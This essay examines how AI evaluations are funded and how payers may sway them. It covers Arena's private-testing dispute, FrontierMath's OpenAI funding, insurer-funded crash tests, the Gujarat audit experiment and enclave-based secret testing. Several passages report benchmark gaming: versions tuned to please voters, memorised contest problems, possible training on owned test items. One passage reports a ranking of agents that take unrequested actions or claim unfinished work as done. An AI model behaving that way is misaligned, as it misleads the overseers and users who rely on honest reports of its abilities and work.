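The company would need five non-exclusive buyers to earn more than it gets from one exclusive sale, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. A foundation that wanted the same tasks for a public test would have to offer close to $2.25 million, even if the tasks had cost far less to write.

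Developers can justify these prices because they use each task so heavily in training. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes five training runs per task, 64 attempts per run, and 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens.

One attempt: 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $7.50

One training run: $7.50 × 64 = $480

Five training runs: $480 × 5 = $2,400

A developer that spends $2,400 on computing for a task has good reason to pay for a well-made one. A tester would spend only $60 on computing to run the task eight times, so the price of the task is a much larger part of the tester's total cost. This argument is sound, although Mechanize sells training tasks and gains if developers accept it.

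One supplier's employee estimated that requests for training tasks outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. This is one person's guess, but it fits the other evidence. Public tests may suffer less from a general shortage of experts than from a shortage of people who can manage them. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but controlling the quality of their work is. Another interviewee thought the best people to make training tasks are probably those who have made widely used benchmarks. A university or nonprofit therefore has to bid against developers for its own most valuable staff, as well as for experts who, according to micro1's figures, already earn more from this work than from their main jobs.

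Suppliers also have little reason to write the tasks that best show what a model cannot do. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, because there are no successful attempts to reinforce. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. Some were willing to include a few harder tasks for later in training, but a safety test needs many tasks that every current model fails.

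The boom does produce some public tests, because suppliers use them as advertising. Scale AI, which sells training data, helped make Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and the exam's organizers offered $500,000 in prizes to question writers. Wohnig and colleagues point out that the organizers kept only questions that several chosen models had failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage against models that weren't used as filters.

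Scale AI ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards, mostly with questions it keeps secret. Secrecy makes it less likely that models have trained on the questions, but readers have to trust Scale AI to choose fair questions and check the answers. In 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion, so a developer now owns almost half of a company that ranks its models. A company that publishes a benchmark can also sell developers training tasks that resemble it, which could raise those customers' scores without anyone leaking test questions.

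### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most detailed dispute about a commercial evaluator concerns Arena, although it began before Arena sold anything. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million comparisons involving 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Arena let developers test several unnamed versions of a model and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

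Arena's scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates skill from wins and losses. If models A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the chance that a voter prefers A is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((s(B) − s(A))/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%. Each score is uncertain because it rests on a limited number of votes. If a developer tests many versions and publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be a lucky one.

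To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from choosing the best of many versions. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, but the body of the paper reports about 50 points from 20.

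In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that the gain would be only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped.

Basic statistics explains most of the disagreement. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9, and the best of 50 about 2.2. Dividing each claimed gain by the matching figure gives the standard deviation it implies.

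| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 50 | 11 | 5 |
| Singh and colleagues, body of the paper | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | 100 | 65 |

Five points is a reasonable estimate of what luck alone adds when each version has thousands of votes, and luck adds more when there are fewer. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, or a standard deviation of about ten, so the best of 27 such copies would gain about 20 points. A gain of 50 or 100 points requires versions that differ in ways voters notice. So LMArena is probably right that luck adds little and that fresh votes remove it.

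A developer can still use private tests to find the version Arena's voters like best, which may not be the best at anything else. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers choose good models. But private testing can mislead readers if the ranked version isn't the one they can use. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that one developer tested 27 versions before a model appeared in second place. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was customized to please human voters and that Meta should have made that clearer. The version Meta released publicly later ranked around 32nd.

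The study also found that access to Arena's data was uneven. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In one experiment, training with a large share of Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a related benchmark. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. The objection is fair, but Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard's rankings closely match the leaderboard's, so the data probably help there to some extent.

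Each side has an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. LMArena says that every developer could run private tests, that it published the policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, fixes part of the problem. Arena marks a score from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and removes the model if the released version differs. But developers may still test several versions in private, withdraw them, and receive users' conversations with them. The study's main recommendation was to publish every score, including those of unreleased versions. Arena would find that harder to accept now that its income comes from selling private analysis to developers.

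### Harms that fall on other people

The main objection to relying on customers is that they pay to learn which model serves them best. Suppose two models summarize research papers equally well, but one would also help a novice make a biological weapon. A drug company would lose almost nothing by choosing the more dangerous one, because the victims of an attack would mostly be other people. It therefore has no commercial reason to pay for a test that distinguishes the two models.

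Leicht also argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that commercial demand supports assurance services for a narrow range of risks, while safety evaluations depend on grants, government contracts or laws that require them.

A cybersecurity index from September 2026 shows where that line falls. Artificial Analysis (2026) made it with IBM, Nvidia and two other companies to help security teams choose a model. It combines three tests of finding and repairing software flaws, two of which use private data from the partners. One has 120 tasks on real open-source software, and another has 131. The index is a substantial test that customers had a reason to want, but none of its tasks require a model to build a working attack.

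Finding a flaw is the first step in an attack, so a high score is some evidence of offensive ability. A low score is much weaker evidence of its absence, because an attacker may already know of a flaw and need help only with exploiting it. The government would still have to pay for tests of offensive ability, or make somebody else pay.

Markets do cover dangers that fall on the buyer. *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026) describes an alignment ranking that Arena added in October 2026. It measures how often models take actions that nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished work that they haven't. A company that gives an agent access to its files has good reason to care about all of these. An agent that often exceeds its instructions may also be harder to control in more serious situations, so some customers' money will support research that matters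 for safety. Customers are less likely to pay to find out whether a model could copy itself to another company's servers.

Developers may want some alarming results too. Leicht argues that a frightening capability advertises a powerful model. This incentive could bring funding for dramatic demonstrations, but it gives developers no reason to fund a careful test that might show their model is unremarkable.

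### Crash tests paid for by insurers

Insurers could fill part of this gap because they often pay for harm to people who never bought the product. The best precedent is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that American car insurers fund. Insurance associations founded it in 1959, and it has published crash-test ratings since 1995. It usually buys cars from dealers, crashes them in its own laboratory and publishes the results for free.

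In the original IIHS frontal test, a car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a barrier with 40% of its width. IIHS found that drivers of cars with the top rating were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. Some of that difference could come from who buys which car, but almost no AI benchmark has evidence this good of its real-world value.

In 2012 IIHS added a harder test in which only a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Many cars did badly, and manufacturers strengthened them. IIHS then suspected that some had strengthened only the side it was testing. In 2016 it ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had top driver-side ratings, and only one did equally well. It published the results and added a passenger-side rating the next year. An AI evaluator that retests a model on unpublished variants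 of a benchmark does much the same thing.

Car accidents cost insurers so much that even a small reduction in claims can pay for crash tests. If American insurers paid $200 billion a year in claims and better crash tests reduced this by 0.1%, they would save $200 million a year.

Total saving: $200 billion × 0.001 = $200 million

Saving for an insurer with 20% of the market: $200 million × 0.2 = $40 million

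If the tests cost $30 million a year, that insurer would gain even if it paid for all of them, which makes the insurers a "privileged group" in Olson's sense. Publishing the results also helps them, because they save money when drivers choose safer cars.

### What AI insurance lacks

AI has no insurance market of that size. If insurers paid $500 million a year in AI claims, the same 0.1% reduction would save them $500,000, half the price of one set of human baselines. Many insurers are trying to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that uses these clauses has less reason to care which model its customers choose.

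Some insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when a system performs worse than expected. An insurer has to measure a system before it can price this cover. But it can keep the results private and use them to offer better terms than its rivals, whereas IIHS is a joint body of insurers with a reason to publish.

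Car insurers also have millions of past claims to compare with crash-test results. AI insurers have few claims, and those involve models that companies soon replace, so they can't easily tell whether a high score predicts lower losses. They may also face many losses at once, because a flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of insured companies, whereas a fault in a car rarely causes accidents for every customer on the same day.

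An insurer pays no more than the policy limit, even when the harm is far larger. If a developer has $1 billion of cover and its model could contribute to $100 billion of damage, the insurer counts at most 1% of that loss when deciding how much to spend on prevention. It may count nothing if the courts wouldn't hold the developer liable for a criminal's use of the model, or if the policy excludes terrorism.

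A legislature could enlarge the market by making developers liable for such harms and requiring them to carry insurance, as nearly all American states require of drivers. Nuclear power is a closer precedent for rare disasters. American law requires reactor owners to have liability cover, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the industry set up a body to inspect its plants. The owners' mutual insurer charges more to cover damage to plants that this body rates poorly, but the public can't read the ratings. To produce public evaluations, a law that required AI developers to buy insurance would also have to require their insurers to publish the tests.

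## Does the payer change the findings?

Each of these payers has some interest in the results. That wouldn't matter if evaluators reported the same findings whoever paid them. Nobody has run a proper experiment on this with AI evaluators, but economists have run one with pollution auditors, who are in a similar position.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

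The court saw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off a firm that files false readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, nevertheless found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

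With the regulator's help, the researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

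At the end of the second year, the colleges made the same checks at a sample of plants still under the old rules. Auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings at these plants as within the legal limit. They rarely claimed that a plant was very clean. For soot and other particles from boiler chimneys, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The repeat measurements put only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

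The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. Part of that drop comes from a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This pattern probably arose because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was only slightly over. Honest reports mattered most where the regulator was likely to act on them, and an honest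 AI evaluation may likewise change little if no authority responds to it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a bundle, which is the experiment's main limit. They expect the parts to depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients. The study offers some weaker evidence about the bonus for accuracy. Auditors reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution when the bonus began, but the researchers hadn't randomized its timing.

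The experiment is thus strong evidence that the whole package worked, but it doesn't show that central payment alone would have worked. An AI fund that paid evaluators from a common pool but never had anyone repeat their tests would copy only part of the treatment. The extra cost in Gujarat was modest, at about $1,300 per plant against benefits tentatively estimated at $7,300.

### Bond ratings and company accounts

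Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the ratings of bonds that both agencies rated between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging them too, the difference disappeared. S&P had raised its ratings mainly for bonds that were riskier or likely to bring in larger fees, as you would expect from a conflict of interest.

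Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from many loans. The agency's internal monitoring team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

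Not every study finds such an effect. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison (2003) examined about 2,000 rating changes and the prices of the affected bonds. If agencies had been delaying downgrades to protect their best clients, investors should have seen those downgrades coming. Covitz and Harrison found little sign of this and concluded that the agencies cared more about their reputations.

Both conclusions could be right for different products. Investors could judge ratings of ordinary corporate bonds against decades of defaults, but they had far less experience with collateralized debt obligations, whose ratings failed badly in the financial crisis. Frontier AI evaluation is closer to the second case, because models change quickly and an evaluator's verdict is hard to compare with later events. In Gujarat, Duflo's team found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more, but the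 value of a good reputation wasn't enough to prevent widespread false reporting.

Studies of financial auditors also have mixed results. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that paid their auditors more for other services, such as consulting. But Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who were paid more for such services were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. Neither study randomized the fees, so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Auditors may also be more careful when deciding whether to warn of failure, because investors will soon find out whether they were right.

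Legislators have mostly kept the basic arrangement. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of auditors while Congress was drafting the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the final law didn't require it. Rotation has a drawback, because each new auditor has to learn the client's books. An AI evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems, so a fund might reasonably assign evaluators for two or three years instead of changing them with every model.

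A smaller reform is to pay before the results are known. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required upfront fees, so that an agency would earn something even if the borrower disliked its rating and chose another agency. The same rule would help an AI evaluator whose report a developer decided not to use.

### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

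The best-documented AI case is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult math problems. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders and made an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns those problems. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. The contract also required OpenAI's permission before Epoch AI could publicly reveal who was paying.

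More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors. It told some of them, but not all, that an AI company was funding the work, and it didn't name the company. So while they were taking care not to leak their problems, they didn't know that OpenAI would receive them.

Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. It had already asked for permission to name OpenAI, but received it only around the time that OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20. Fortune (2025) reports that o3 scored just over 25% in OpenAI's demonstration, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored under 2%. Also on December 20, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The updated paper still didn't say that OpenAI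 had access to most of the problems and solutions.

That became widely known in January 2025 through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied there that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. A reader urged him to get this in writing, but one of the contributing mathematicians doubted it would help much. Outsiders would have no obvious way to check whether OpenAI had kept its word, and people often train on data without noticing.

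Besiroglu also said that Epoch AI had a held-out set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote around the same time that Epoch AI was still developing this set and hadn't yet verified o3's score, though he personally believed the score was legitimate. Epoch AI then clarified that the set would have 50 problems, and that OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that o3 should face problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He had a point, since a company that has the questions can hire mathematicians to answer them.

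In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had reported 25% in December, but it said at the time that this score came from very heavy use of computing, and the released model used less. BusinessGhana explains that the lower score therefore doesn't mean OpenAI had lied.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to publish both. Its benchmark page now discloses OpenAI's role. Epoch AI also withheld more of Tier 4, a later set of 50 research-level problems. OpenAI has neither the questions nor the answers for 20 of them. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, other developers have only twelve public samples from the whole benchmark.

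### What the held-out problems reveal

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, the models should do better on the problems whose solutions it has than on the others. Epoch AI has published this comparison for two of these models, in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problem set | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch AI holds them out |
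|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. That is good evidence against the simplest suspicion, that seeing the problems raised the scores, at least for these models. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems for which OpenAI has the solutions. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its standard error is about 7.5 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about −5 to 25 points, and the comparison could miss a moderate advantage.

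The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty. Epoch AI could check this by comparing scores on both groups for models from Anthropic and Google, which have neither the questions nor the solutions. If Claude also did ten points better on the first group, difficulty would probably explain the gap.

But held-out problems can't detect every use of the benchmark. OpenAI could run many experimental models on its copy and keep the design changes that raised the score. If those changes made the models better at mathematics in general, scores on the held-out problems would rise too. Several commenters on LessWrong thought this was the more valuable use, and no rival developer could do the same. OpenAI staff have denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3.

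The public record shows that OpenAI's money bought exclusive access to most of a benchmark and, for a time, control over who knew about the arrangement, but it doesn't show that the money led to a higher score. The arrangement was probably avoidable, because one commenter estimated from Epoch AI's job advertisements that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals offered grants of that size.

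### Who paid to correct the answers

FrontierMath also had many faulty problems. Epoch AI once reported that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and it used 10% as a cautious estimate. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The new version came out in June, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

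Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a client that paid for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, but gives no amount. So a developer helped pay to correct the answers that Epoch AI would use to judge the developer's own models.

An audit like this could favour the payer without any dishonesty. When a strong model disagrees with the official answer, a reviewer has good reason to recheck it. If reviewers do this mostly for one company's models, they will mostly find the errors that lowered that company's scores. For example, Epoch AI found two faulty problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro and gave several OpenAI models credit for solving them.

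The full audit doesn't seem to have had this effect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models and the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. These results make a large bias towards OpenAI unlikely, though outsiders can't check the corrections because most of the problems are secret.

One of Epoch AI's newer tests avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 mathematical questions that were all unsolved in August 2026. Anyone can read the questions and the code, and a computer program checks the proofs. No funder can own a secret set of answers, because no answers existed. But Epoch AI still needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. That model was the only one of the first five to solve any of the questions, and it solved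 two.

### Five ways to influence an evaluator

A rule against evaluators taking fees deals only with payment. A developer can also influence an evaluator through the choice of evaluator, access to the model, control over publication, and the careers of the evaluator's staff.

Payment can affect findings even when the contract doesn't mention them. In response to a Future of Life Institute survey about the testing of o3 before release, OpenAI said it had paid some private consultants, but that payment never depended on what they found. A consultant who hopes for another contract may still prefer not to annoy the client.

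A developer can also choose an evaluator who is lenient or not very good at eliciting what a model can do, and benefit from that choice without having to pay or persuade anyone. Another company that answered the survey said it had arranged outside testing but preferred not to name the testers, so readers couldn't judge whether it had chosen well.

Developers can influence even an evaluator that refuses their money, because they control access to their models. METR, for example, can't test an unreleased model without the developer's consent. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that companies share their private models voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing periods and limited access.

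Chan's account fits METR's admission that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies in its risk report. METR can test a released model as an ordinary customer, but the result comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

Control over publication can change what the public learns even when it doesn't affect the findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers may publish freely about a model after its release if they test the released version independently. Results from testing before release are covered by a confidentiality agreement or need prior approval. OpenAI and the evaluator may agree on excerpts for the system card, but OpenAI has the final say. An evaluator could therefore write an honest report and the public might see only the reassuring parts. The FrontierMath contract imposed a similar control, but over news of the funding.

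The best evidence on how job prospects affect evaluators comes from credit ratings. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts rated their future employers higher than other agencies did, but they didn't inflate their ratings of other companies. But Elisabeth Kempf (2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate analysts, so hopes of a better job can also encourage careful work. AI evaluators may face both incentives. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic during an assessment of the company illustrates the risk, though a developer would presumably also want to hire people who are good at finding flaws.

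The table compares how far four arrangements leave each kind of influence open to the company under test.

| Influence | Gujarat's old rules | Evaluator funded by donors, with voluntary access | Pooled fund that assigns evaluators | Regulator with a legal right to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Open | Mostly closed | Closed | Closed |
| Choice of evaluator | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
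| Access | Mostly closed, because the law required audits | Open | Open, unless members must grant access | Closed |
| Publication | Mostly closed, because reports went to the regulator | Open for unreleased models | Depends on the contract | Closed to the company, but the regulator may keep results secret |
| Careers | Open | Open | Open | Open |

With either a pooled fund or a donor-funded evaluator, the developer doesn't pay the evaluator directly, but only the fund takes away the developer's choice of evaluator. Neither can guarantee the evaluator access without a contract or a law. In Gujarat, plants couldn't legally refuse an audit, but their influence over the choice and payment of auditors was enough to corrupt the reports.

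### A Gujarat experiment for AI

Researchers could test these ideas on AI evaluators. In one group, developers would choose and pay their evaluators as they do now. In the other, an independent fund would pick an evaluator at random from a qualified list and pay a flat fee. There are only a few frontier developers, so researchers would have to randomize individual jobs, such as testing one model for cyber abilities, instead of whole companies.

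A second team would repeat some of the tests in both groups without knowing the first team's results, using the same model version and computing budget. The main outcome would be the share of reports that say a model can't do something the second team shows it can. The researchers could also record whether developers added safeguards after a bad result, as the plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution.

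The truth about an AI model is harder to establish than the truth about a chimney's emissions. Two competent teams may get different results because one wrote better prompts. To get around this, the researchers could train a harmless model to have a specific hidden ability, so that they know the right answer in advance, and include it among the models that evaluators receive. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They couldn't easily do that with a factory's pollution, but it is quite practical with software.

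The experiment should also separate some of the changes that the Gujarat study combined. Half of the evaluators in each group could have guaranteed access for two years, while the others would depend on the developer for access to each new model. If evaluators with guaranteed access reported more problems regardless of who paid them, that would support Chan's explanation. If only the payer made a difference, pooled funding would deserve more attention.

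The number of jobs is a serious constraint. Suppose that 29% of reports under the current system were falsely reassuring, as in Gujarat, and that the reform cut this to 6%. The researchers would need about 42 reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the reform only halved the rate, they would need about 126 in each group. They would need more if several reports concerned the same developer, or if they separated payment from access. For comparison, the 75 system cards in the study of evaluators' funding contained only about 166 outside evaluations.

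In a cheaper experiment, researchers could give many evaluators identical records of a model's behaviour, and tell half of them that the developer had hired them and the other half that a public body had. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) did something similar with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assessed the risk posed by the same offenders. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, and the difference was larger on the scale that required more judgement. An AI version would show whether the payer affects how evaluators interpret evidence, but not whether it affects how hard they look for it.

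The full experiment would need developers' consent, and the companies with the most to hide might refuse. In Gujarat, the regulator wrote to the plants that the rules had changed. The EU AI Office, which can evaluate a model without its developer's agreement, is probably best placed to do the same.

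## Can secret items or inside access replace public tests?

Even an evaluator with no ties to a developer has to decide how much of a test to publish. Some evaluators publish the rules but keep the test items secret. Others work inside a developer's organization, where they can study what no benchmark measures, such as how staff respond to an alarm.

### Secret questions, public rules

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching a model's answers to the key, and the formula that combines the results into a score. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it measures it. They recommend hybrid benchmarks, with private content and public design.

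GPT-4's results on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, are an example of what can happen when questions are public. It solved ten out of ten older problems but none of ten recent ones. If the two groups had been equally hard, all ten successes would have fallen in the older group by chance only about once in 185,000 tries. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but it is more likely that GPT-4 had memorised the older ones.

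Economic theory offers another reason to keep parts of a test secret. Suppose a test covers coding and medicine, and a developer has ten units of effort to divide between them. The evaluator announces that a coin toss will decide whether coding counts for 80% of the score and medicine for 20%, or the reverse.

All effort on coding: 8 points or 2 points, an average of 5

Effort split equally: 5 points either way

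A developer that dislikes risk will split its effort between skills if it doesn't know how much each will count. If it knew that coding would count for 80%, it would work only on coding. Truong and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Ederer and others showing that this kind of uncertainty can work better than any open scoring rule. The result assumes that the developer is averse to risk and knows better than the evaluator which skills come easily to it. A rich company that can try many versions of a model may not mind the risk.

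The evaluator in this example can still publish the weights after the test. Truong and colleagues would keep the scoring rule private as content, but they also list scoring criteria among the things that should be transparent. Making the criteria transparent is better. A developer can train on a published question, but it gains much less from learning how the makers chose the questions, how many attempts a model gets and who checks the answers. Everyone else needs those details to judge whether a failure is meaningful.

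The College Board, which runs the SAT university entrance exam in the US, keeps its current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' university grades. A university can therefore judge the exam without seeing the questions. Similarly, NIST tests companies' face recognition software on images the companies haven't seen, often keeps the images secret afterwards, and publishes detailed results.

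But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders had never seen most of the faulty problems in FrontierMath, for example, so they couldn't have found the mistakes. A benchmark maker could let an outside expert inspect a random sample of items, and could publish items after retiring them.

### A secret test can leak on first use

To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally sends the test questions to the developer's servers, which can store them, so the first test may expose them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions "zero-data retention where needed", which means that OpenAI doesn't keep the prompts, but outsiders can't easily check that.

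NIST can keep its face recognition tests secret because companies give it their software to run. A frontier AI developer won't hand over its model's weights, because anyone who copied them would have the model, so an evaluator can't keep its questions secret in the same way.

In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported a test in which neither side had to show the other its confidential material. AVERI is a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, on unused prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark of hazardous requests. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software.

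The test ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Enclaves normally protect a customer from the computer's owner, but this one had to protect Google and AVERI from each other, so both had to agree on the code before the test began.

Google and AVERI each wanted to inspect the other's code, because Google's could have copied out AVERI's prompts and AVERI's could have copied out Google's weights. But some of that code was a trade secret. OpenMined's method breaks a program into small parts and lets its owner black out the sensitive ones. The blacked-out parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over the network. Software checks that they comply, so an evaluator can approve code it can't fully read.

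Both sides then approved the run and agreed on who would receive the results. The hardware produced an attestation, a signed record of the code running in the enclave, which each side could compare with the code it had approved. The encrypted weights and prompts entered the enclave only after that. The model answered the prompts, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on the same model, using its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. These tests were an advance on a 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

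The pilot showed that an evaluator can test a proprietary model on prompts that its developer cannot see, as long as both accept some gaps in the protection. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), by OpenMined's Andrew Trask and co-authors who include Google staff, describes these gaps. Google's code was too complicated to convert completely, so AVERI accepted some parts that it could neither inspect nor restrict to the approved list. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published version. And Google's services sign and verify the attestation, so even an evaluator that distrusted Google would have to rely on Google.

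An enclave also doesn't by itself show that the model inside is the one the developer sells. An evaluator could check this by sending ordinary prompts to both models and comparing the answers, much as Artificial Analysis does with accounts under other names.

The public learned almost nothing about Gemini from the pilot because AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no score. An enclave protects the questions, but the evaluator still needs a contract that lets it publish the results.

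### What a frontier version would cost

Trask and his co-authors cite Nvidia's finding that encryption adds less than 5% to computing costs. If that held for larger tests, the extra expense would be small.

PaperBench, one agent: $9,500 × 0.05 = $475

Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 21,730 runs: $40,000 × 0.05 = $2,000

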